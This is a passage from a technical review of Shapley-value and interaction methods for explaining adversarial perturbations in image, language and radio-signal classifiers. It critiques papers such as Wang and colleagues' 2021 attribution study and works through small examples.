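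*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) clarifies how the Shapley value differs from integrated gradients. Both are integrals over t, but integrated gradients runs the network on a single image with every unit at strength t, while the Shapley value uses Owen's extension of the game, in which each unit is fully on with probability t. For x₁x₂², this extension is the product of the two probabilities, because the output is 1 when both units are on and 0 otherwise. Each unit's slope at t is therefore t, which averages ½.

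The difference matters even more for interactions. The 2021 paper measures the interaction within a group as the value of the fused group minus the sum of its members' ordinary values, and uses it to cluster pixels. In the limit of large K, the fused group and its separate members follow the same straight path, so integrated gradients gives the group the sum of its members' values. The measured interaction is therefore zero for every group in any network.

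At finite K, the gradient step can also reverse the sign of the interaction. Suppose that in the three-unit game, the margin responds linearly when only part of one region's perturbation is present. A and B each have a value of 13/6 for any K. The exact value of the fused pair is 13/3 + 1/(6K), so the interaction is 1/(6K). Estimating the fused value from gradients gives an interaction of −7/(3K), because adding the two gradients leaves out the effect of switching on parts of A and B together. With K = 10, the result is −0.23, although A and B strongly reinforce each other. Ranking groups by the strength of their interaction could still be useful, since a common factor of 1/K doesn't affect the order, but the signs are unreliable, as are comparisons between studies that use different values of K.

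### Tensor networks

Several recent methods fit a simpler function, called a surrogate, to a sample of coalitions and compute the values exactly on the surrogate. Heidari and colleagues use a tensor network, which represents a table of 2^n worths as a product of much smaller tables. Shared indices link these tables, and the number of values an index can take, called the bond dimension, limits how complicated the dependence between groups of units can be. A chain for 256 units with a bond dimension of 16 needs about 131,000 numbers instead of 10^77.

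The method finds a Shapley value by evaluating the surrogate with unit i on and off while varying the weight on all the other units. The difference between the two outputs is a polynomial in that weight, so n points determine it. In Owen's form, the polynomial for A in the three-unit game is 1 + 3t − t², which averages 13/6 over t from 0 to 1. The polynomial for the pair A and B is 3 − t, which averages 2.5. A Shapley value takes 2n evaluations of the surrogate and a pairwise interaction takes 4(n − 1), with no further runs of the original network.

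Hasegawa and Okada (2025), in *Interaction Tensor SHAP*, conclude that the difficulty of computing the Shapley–Taylor index comes from how the surrogate represents the worths, not from the index itself. If the worths are given as a tensor train, in which the small tables form a chain, parallel computers can calculate the index efficiently. For tensor networks of arbitrary shape, the calculation is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. An analyst who starts with a neural network still has to find an accurate tensor train, and there may not be a small one.

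Heidari and colleagues prove that if every worth in the surrogate is within ε of the true one, each Shapley value is off by at most 2ε and each pairwise interaction by at most 4ε. The guarantee depends on the worst error over all 2^n coalitions, which nobody can check when n is large. The bound on interactions is also loose compared with their typical size. An error of 0.05 margin points in the worths allows an error of up to 0.2 in every interaction.

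On the diabetes network, the method reached an average cosine similarity of 0.994 for single features and 0.637 for pairs, but only 0.143 for sets of three. It was about as accurate on pairs as KernelSHAP-IQ with a budget of 1,000 runs, and it took 3.9 milliseconds per explanation, compared with 633 for KernelSHAP-IQ. Fitting the surrogate adds 65 milliseconds, which reduces the speedup from about 160 times to about 9. Even that speedup depends on sharing one surrogate among many similar inputs, and in a perturbation game each photograph and each attack would need its own.

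Heidari and Rabusseau adapt the idea to graphs, such as molecules, where the atoms are the players and the bonds connect them. They give the tensor network the same shape as the graph, assuming that distant atoms affect each other mostly through the atoms between them. On molecules with up to 20 atoms, the estimates had a cosine similarity with the exact values of above 0.99 for single atoms and about 0.96 to 0.97 for pairs. As few as 50 runs of the original model were enough to estimate the single-atom values.

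The cost of fitting again matters. Heidari and Rabusseau compared the total time with that of GraphSHAP-IQ, another method for graphs, on 20 molecules:

| Explanations of the same molecule | Tensor network | GraphSHAP-IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 20 | 238 seconds | 232 seconds |
| 100 | 407 seconds | 1,158 seconds |

With a faster training setup, which took about 4 seconds, the tensor network was ahead after about five explanations.

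An image grid is also a graph, with each region connected to its neighbours, but it would be much harder to handle than a molecule. The bound on the computation grows as the bond dimension raised to the power of the graph's treewidth plus one, where treewidth measures how far the graph is from a tree. A 16 × 16 grid has a treewidth of 16, so even a bond dimension of 4 would give a factor of 4^17, or about 17 billion.

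### Searching for a few strong interactions

The largest interaction searches so far have been on language models. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) extends them from about 20 inputs to about 1,000. The players are the words or sentences of a text, and a mask replaces each absent player. A thousand words form about 8 trillion sets of five, so the method can't test each set. Instead, it assumes that only a few sets matter and that most of these are small.

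SPEX writes the worth as a sum of Fourier terms, one for each set of players T:

v(S) = Σ_T F(T) (−1)^{|S ∩ T|}.

Each term changes sign when an odd number of the players in T are switched. SPEX chooses groups of masks that add many of the coefficients F(T) together, aiming for at most one large coefficient in each total. It then switches selected players throughout a group and uses the pattern of signs to identify the set T that the large coefficient belongs to. Switching the players one at a time would take n such tests, but an error-correcting code reduces this to about t log n, where t is the largest set size the code is designed for.

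The total number of runs is about C × 2^b × t × log n, where n is the number of inputs, C is the number of separate groupings and 2^b is the number of totals in each. Kang and colleagues use C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5. With a base-2 logarithm, these values give about 38,000 runs for 1,000 inputs.

An analyst can calculate Shapley interactions from the Fourier coefficients. The interaction I_ij is the sum of 4F(T)/(|T| − 1) over all sets T that contain i and j and have an even number of members. In the three-unit game, F for A and B is 0.625, so I_AB is 2.5.

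Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two sets of reading questions. It predicted the models' outputs on randomly masked texts up to 20% better than methods that score only single inputs. In one review, it found the combination "never fails", whereas single-word methods gave both words positive scores. But random masks hide about half of the inputs, so the test almost never includes a 1,000-word text with only a few words missing, even though I_ij weights all context sizes equally.

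*ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold. It fits a collection of decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the important interactions from the trees. It also reproduces the model's outputs about 20% more accurately than single-input methods.

Both methods rely on a few interactions explaining most of the output. This is plausible for a review whose meaning depends on one phrase, but less obvious for an adversarial perturbation. Such a perturbation can succeed by pushing thousands of weak features in the harmful direction, and its interactions may be just as widely spread.

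Because the Shapley value is linear, an analyst can correct for a surrogate that fits poorly. The Shapley value of the true game is the value of the surrogate plus the value of the difference between the two games. The analyst can compute the first term exactly and estimate the second by sampling orders. The sum is unbiased however poor the surrogate is, provided the sampled orders were not used to fit it, and a good surrogate leaves only a small difference to estimate. The same correction works for I_ij, which is also linear. To check the result on a photograph, the analyst can merge the perturbation into 12 regions, run all 4,096 coalitions, and compare the estimates with the exact values.

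## Which image regions matter to an attack, and which perturbed pixels work together

Most of the games so far start from a finished attack. In their 2021 paper on attributions and interactions, Wang and colleagues define a game in which the attacker adapts to each coalition. They divide the photograph into an 8 × 8 grid, and a coalition is a set of squares that the attacker may change. Its worth, which they call the attacking cost, is the size of the perturbation the attacker needs in those squares to make the network predict a chosen wrong class. They also search a fixed perturbation for groups of pixels that work together.

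### What a region saves the attacker

An attacker who may change one more square should be able to succeed with a smaller perturbation. If the attack needs a perturbation of size 3 when the bird's head is off limits and 2 when it isn't, being able to change the head reduces the size by 1. The paper's formula subtracts the first size from the second, so the most useful squares get the most negative Shapley values. The paper's maps use the opposite sign and show useful squares in dark red. The scores below use the maps' sign, so a square's score is the average reduction in perturbation size it allows.

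With an empty coalition, the attacker could change no pixels and so could not fool the network. Wang and colleagues therefore extend the image by a sixth in width and height, and let the attacker change the added border in every coalition. The border has 36% of the original image's area, equal to about 23 of the 64 squares. The scores therefore divide up the reduction in the perturbation's size compared with an attack on the border alone, and they would change if the border were easier or harder to exploit. In the supplement, they tried other borders and grids. Changing the border's width altered the maps slightly, but by less than the maps of scores differed from maps of the perturbation's size.

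Some squares in the maps have negative scores, which Wang and colleagues interpret as regions that make the attack harder. An attack that always found the smallest perturbation could not produce negative scores, because it could leave the extra square unchanged. The negative scores must arise because the attack algorithms only approximate the smallest perturbation. One of them minimizes a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a measure of the attack's failure, so it may produce a larger perturbation that makes the network more confident in its wrong answer.

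*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) had already defined a similar measure, the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation confined to a given set of features, and used it to test other explanations. If an explanation ranks the features well, small changes to its top features should alter the prediction, and changes to the remaining features should be less effective when the top ones are held fixed.

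Another approach is to count the adversarial examples that become impossible when a feature is fixed. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, find every minimal set of features that an attacker can change to alter the prediction. Fixing any one feature in a set rules out all the adversarial examples that depend on that set, so its features share the credit equally. In their example, one adversarial example changes features 1 and 2, four change features 1 and 3, and two change features 2 and 3. Features 1, 2 and 3 therefore get credit for 2.5, 1.5 and 3 examples. The paper divides these by the number of sets, three, to give scores of 5/6, 1/2 and 1.

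Unlike SHAP scores, these scores are zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant in the logical sense. But the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially, and Huang and colleagues tested the method on decision trees, boosted trees and logistic regression, not on neural networks.

### Comparing two kinds of attack

Wang and colleagues computed their maps for an attack that minimizes the L2 norm and for one that limits the L-infinity norm. To compare two maps, they rescaled each one so that its lowest square was 0 and its highest was 1. They calculated the overlap by adding up the smaller of the two values in every square and dividing by the sum of the larger values, so identical maps have an overlap of 1. They also compared the magnitudes of the two perturbations, measured by the L2 norm of the changes in each square.

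The experiments covered three networks and four collections of photographs, of faces, birds, dogs and everyday objects. Each average came from only 10 images. The ranges across the four collections were:

| Network | Overlap of the scores | Overlap of the magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.729–0.749 | 0.526–0.668 |
| VGG-16 | 0.681–0.742 | 0.474–0.543 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.707–0.762 | 0.497–0.552 |

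The scores overlapped more than the magnitudes in all twelve comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two attacks rely on similar regions even though they distribute their changes differently.

These overlaps are less impressive than they look. Two maps of independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, would have an overlap of about 0.5, because the smaller number in each pair averages 1/3 and the larger averages 2/3. The overlap for the magnitudes is close to this chance level. If each value is instead the average of two such random numbers, the values cluster around the middle and the overlap of unrelated maps rises to 0.62.

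Cropping could also increase the overlap. Wang and colleagues cropped every photograph to the object it showed, so maps of two different photographs might both have high scores near the centre. Comparing the L2 map of one photograph with the L-infinity map of another would give a fairer baseline.

The rescaling may partly explain the low overlap of the magnitudes. An L-infinity attack often changes all regions by nearly the same amount, and stretching the magnitudes to fill the range from 0 to 1 exaggerates the small differences between regions.

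A similar pattern appears even in a model that just adds up its inputs. Suppose the logit margin is a weighted sum of three numbers, with a weight of 3 in square A, 1 in square B and 1 in the border, and the attacker has to raise it by 1. The smallest L-infinity perturbation is 1 divided by the sum of the weights that the attacker can use. For the L2 norm, it is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. The results are:

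| | Square A | Square B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the full L2 attack | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Score for the L2 attack | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Change in the full L-infinity attack | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Score for the L-infinity attack | 0.53 | 0.28 |

The L-infinity attack changes both squares equally because it changes every number by the maximum allowed, but A saves almost twice as much as B. Similar scores with dissimilar magnitudes can therefore result from how the two norms measure size, rather than from any property of deep networks.

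The maps are still useful because they show which regions contribute most to an L-infinity attack when the perturbation itself looks uniform. In one portrait, the L-infinity perturbation covered the whole picture, but the scores were concentrated on the face. The supplement also compares the two cost maps with a map of how much each perturbed pixel changed the class scores. All three maps usually highlighted similar areas, such as a dog's head, but they differed for a potted plant.

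### Searching for groups of pixels

In the game with a fixed perturbation, Wang and colleagues treat each block of 4 × 4 pixels as a player. The worth is the target class's score minus the true class's score. They want to divide the perturbation into components whose blocks interact strongly with each other and only weakly with the rest. Their method works upwards from small groups:

1. Compute an interaction index for groups of four neighbouring blocks.
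2. Merge the groups with the largest absolute interactions, using a threshold that about 20% of the groups exceed.
3. Treat each merged group as one player and repeat, with a threshold that about half of the new groups exceed, until each component contains 64 blocks.

Because the method sets its thresholds by rank, it would find components in any perturbation, even one whose interactions were all tiny. It also uses absolute values, so blocks in the same component may hinder each other.

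Wang and colleagues compared standard ResNets with adversarially trained ones on photographs of birds (CUB200-2011) and of everyday objects (Pascal VOC). They counted a component as foreground if it had more pixels on the object than on the background. They also removed each component from the full perturbation and recorded whether the true class's score or the target's score changed more:

| Network and data | Foreground, standard | Foreground, adversarially trained | Mainly true class, standard | Mainly true class, adversarially trained |
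|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, birds | 63.8% | 80.8% | 62.8% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-34, birds | 69.0% | 78.6% | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 62.6% | 84.9% | 58.2% | 82.8% |
| ResNet-18, objects | 55.6% | 90.4% | 34.9% | 55.3% |
| ResNet-34, objects | 66.2% | 85.7% | 43.8% | 63.1% |
| ResNet-50, objects | 60.8% | 89.2% | 31.6% | 48.2% |

Both shares were higher after adversarial training in all six comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that perturbations of adversarially trained networks interact more on the foreground and that more of their components work by lowering the true class's score.

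The components usually didn't match visual concepts. In one portrait, a single component covered the neck, the hair and other areas with no obvious connection. All of these results depend on whether the index finds pixels that work together.

### What the group index measures

For a group G, the index is the Shapley value of the whole group, fused into a single player, minus the sum of its members' ordinary Shapley values:

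I[G] = φ_[G] − Σ_{i in G} φ_i.

The published article by Wang and colleagues has the same formula as the preprint, and the pseudocode in the supplement repeats it, so the experiments probably used it.

Dividends make it possible to derive what this formula measures. Take any set T that has a members inside the group and b outside, with a at least 1. The ordinary Shapley values divide d(T) equally among a + b units, so the group's members together receive a/(a + b) of it. Once the group is fused, only b + 1 players are needed to complete T, and the fused player receives 1/(b + 1). The contribution of T to the index is the difference:

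d(T) × [1/(b + 1) − a/(a + b)] = d(T) × b(1 − a) / [(b + 1)(a + b)].

If T lies entirely inside the group, b and the contribution are both zero, so the index leaves out all the synergy that belongs to the group alone. If T has two or more members inside the group and at least one outside, the factor is negative, so an effect that requires all of T's members lowers the index.

Wang and colleagues were looking for groups that work perfectly together and never interact with the rest of the perturbation. Such a group gets an index of zero.

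The index can also have the wrong sign. The earlier attack needs the ear and at least one of eight carpet patches, so the patches duplicate each other. Their ordinary values add up to 0.111, but the fused carpet gets 0.5, so the index is +0.389, which Wang and colleagues would read as cooperation. If the attack instead needed the ear and all eight patches, their ordinary values would add up to 0.889 and the fused carpet would still get 0.5. The index would be −0.389, which they would read as conflict, even though the attack would need every patch.

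For the pair AB in the three-unit game, the index is 1/6, as calculated earlier, while the pairwise interaction is 2.5. The 1/6 comes entirely from the dividend of −1 for all three units, and the dividend of 3 for A and B contributes nothing. The other two pairs also get 1/6, so the index can't distinguish the pair that makes the attack succeed from the pairs whose units slightly hinder each other.

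Wang and colleagues' shortcut for computing the index causes another problem. To evaluate many groups at once, they also merge other components at random. Synergy inside the group still cancels, but the factor for wider effects now depends on which components are merged. For an effect that needs two members of the group and four outside units, the factor is −2/15 if the outside units are separate and +1/6 if they are merged into one. The sub-pixel approximation described earlier adds more errors.

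### Earlier and later definitions from the same group

A definition that avoids this fault appears in two earlier papers from the same research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) and *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). This definition also starts from the value of the fused group, but it subtracts the Shapley value each member has in a game where the other members are always absent.

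With this definition, an effect that needs at least two members of the group contributes d(T)/(b + 1), and all other effects cancel. For a pair, the index equals the pairwise interaction, so it is 2.5 for AB. In the carpet examples, the index is −3.5 when any one patch is enough and +0.5 when the attack needs all eight, so its sign is correct in both cases.

The 2021 paper describes a member's value in words as what it would contribute on its own, which matches the earlier definition, but the formula uses values from a game in which all the members can be present. Changing the formula would fix the index but would require recomputing the components.

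The earlier papers studied language networks, where it is easier to judge whether a group of inputs makes sense. In "he is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a novice, though neither does alone. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues build a tree for the whole sentence by merging neighbouring words or phrases that interact strongly.

Even the sound index is a sum, so positive and negative effects inside a group can cancel. Zhang, Xie and colleagues address this by dividing the group into smaller coalitions twice, once to maximize the sum of the coalitions' values and once to minimize it. The difference between the two sums measures how strongly the members interact, counting both positive and negative effects.

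In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, a later paper from the same research team, Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023) study the mismatch between a group's value and the sum of its members' values. They prove that the mismatch comes from effects that involve only some of the group's members. This doesn't contradict the derivation above, in which an effect involving all the members can also contribute, because their theorem defines the group's value differently. That value counts only the effects that involve every member, and gives the group a share of each in proportion to its size. Their result therefore doesn't justify the index in the 2021 paper.

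Zheng and colleagues also measure whether a group acts as a unit. They divide the strength of the effects that involve the whole group by the strength of all the effects that involve any of its members. With dividends as the effects, the pair AB in the three-unit game gets 0.65, and the other two pairs get 0.13 each.

They tested the measure on networks trained to reproduce formulas with known interactions. Groups that always acted together scored 0.948 on average, those that sometimes did scored 0.590, and those that never did scored 0.013. A test like this would have exposed the fault in the perturbation components, because a group designed to work together and independently of everything else would have had an index of zero.

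### Which findings survive

The fault doesn't affect the cost maps, which use ordinary Shapley values and no group index. The reservations about these maps concern the small number of images, the baseline for the overlap, and the attack algorithms.

The table of components still shows a consistent difference between the two kinds of network, but its groups may not be groups of cooperating pixels, because the index mostly responds to effects that link a group to the rest of the perturbation. A simpler explanation for the foreground result is that changes to the object have larger effects of every kind in adversarially trained networks. Summing the foreground blocks' ordinary Shapley values would test this without any grouping.

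The faulty index affects only which blocks are grouped together. It doesn't distort the measured effect of each component on the two class scores, because that effect comes from running the network. Repeating the measurement on random groups of neighbouring blocks would show whether the difference between the networks depends on the grouping.

The labels also need careful interpretation because Wang and colleagues compare absolute changes, so a component that raised the true class's score could be labeled as mainly lowering it. They also remove each component only from the full perturbation, so the result describes its effect when all the other components are present.

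The finding that components don't match visual concepts is weak evidence, because pixels that work together might well follow the outlines of objects and this index would not have detected them.

### Maps of frequencies and radio signals

Later researchers have mapped the effects of perturbations in other ways, often by frequency instead of position. A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, with broad areas of light and dark at low frequencies and fine texture at high ones. Each frequency or band of frequencies can then be treated as a player.

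*Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (2020) compares a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. The standard network was more sensitive to high frequencies, which the paper links to the network classifying an attacked photograph of a primate as an insect. The adversarially trained network depended mainly on low frequencies.

In 2022, Chen, Ren and Yan, in *Rethinking and Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar difference in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. To compute Shapley values for frequencies, they set absent frequencies to zero and scored each set of frequencies by the network's output for the true class. In the standard network, the average Shapley values of high frequencies were near zero on clean images and clearly negative on attacked ones. In the adversarially trained network, they were near zero on both.

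Chen and colleagues also averaged the absolute values for each of the ten classes, so that positive and negative values couldn't cancel. In classes where high frequencies mattered more to the standard network, the adversarially trained network tended to be less accurate under attack, with a correlation of −0.88. With only ten classes, the correlation could reflect some other difference between them, such as whether they are animals or vehicles.

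These values describe parts of the image, so they don't directly show which parts of a perturbation cause errors. Chen and colleagues tested that separately by splitting the adversarial perturbation into two parts, one with the frequencies that had positive Shapley values in the image and one with those that had negative values. The first part alone caused almost as many errors as the full perturbation, and far more than the second. This suggests that the attack works mainly by disrupting frequencies that support the right answer, provided the first part isn't simply larger.

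*Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024) extends the approach to many convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. It treats low frequencies as more robust because the signal-to-noise ratio of a perturbed photograph falls quickly as frequency rises. It also notes that low frequencies alone are not enough for high accuracy, so a network can't become robust just by ignoring the rest.

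In *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) approximated Shapley values for a network that identifies how a radio transmitter has encoded a signal, treating 128 successive points of the received signal as the players. They used expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many reference signals. As they strengthened a PGD attack from 0 to 0.025 and then to 0.1, the values fell and more of them became negative.

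Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that Shapley values reveal the harm done by an attack. But the values add up to the network's output for the attacked signal minus its average output for the reference signals, so with fixed references, their sum has to fall when an attack lowers the output for the correct class. The references were also attacked signals, so a negative value doesn't mean that perturbing that point lowered the output compared with leaving it alone. Using the original signal as the reference would measure that effect.

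Dong and colleagues still used the values to defend the network. They removed the points with the most negative average values and retrained the network on attacked signals without them. Against the basic iterative method, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps, this raised accuracy by about 15%, 38%, 49% and 51% at four increasing strengths, compared with the original network. The gains combine the effects of removing points and of retraining, so they don't show how much the Shapley values contributed.

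None of these maps guarantees that high scores fall on the features an attacker changed. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) proves such a guarantee for classifiers that vote over many random groups of features. An attacker can change only the votes of groups that contain a modified feature, and must change enough of them to change the result. This tends to raise the importance of the modified features for the new, wrong label. Given a limit on how many features the attacker can modify, the paper derives a minimum number of modified features that must appear among those with the highest scores. The proof depends on the voting, so it doesn't cover an ordinary network, and an attack that slightly changes every pixel would exceed any useful limit.
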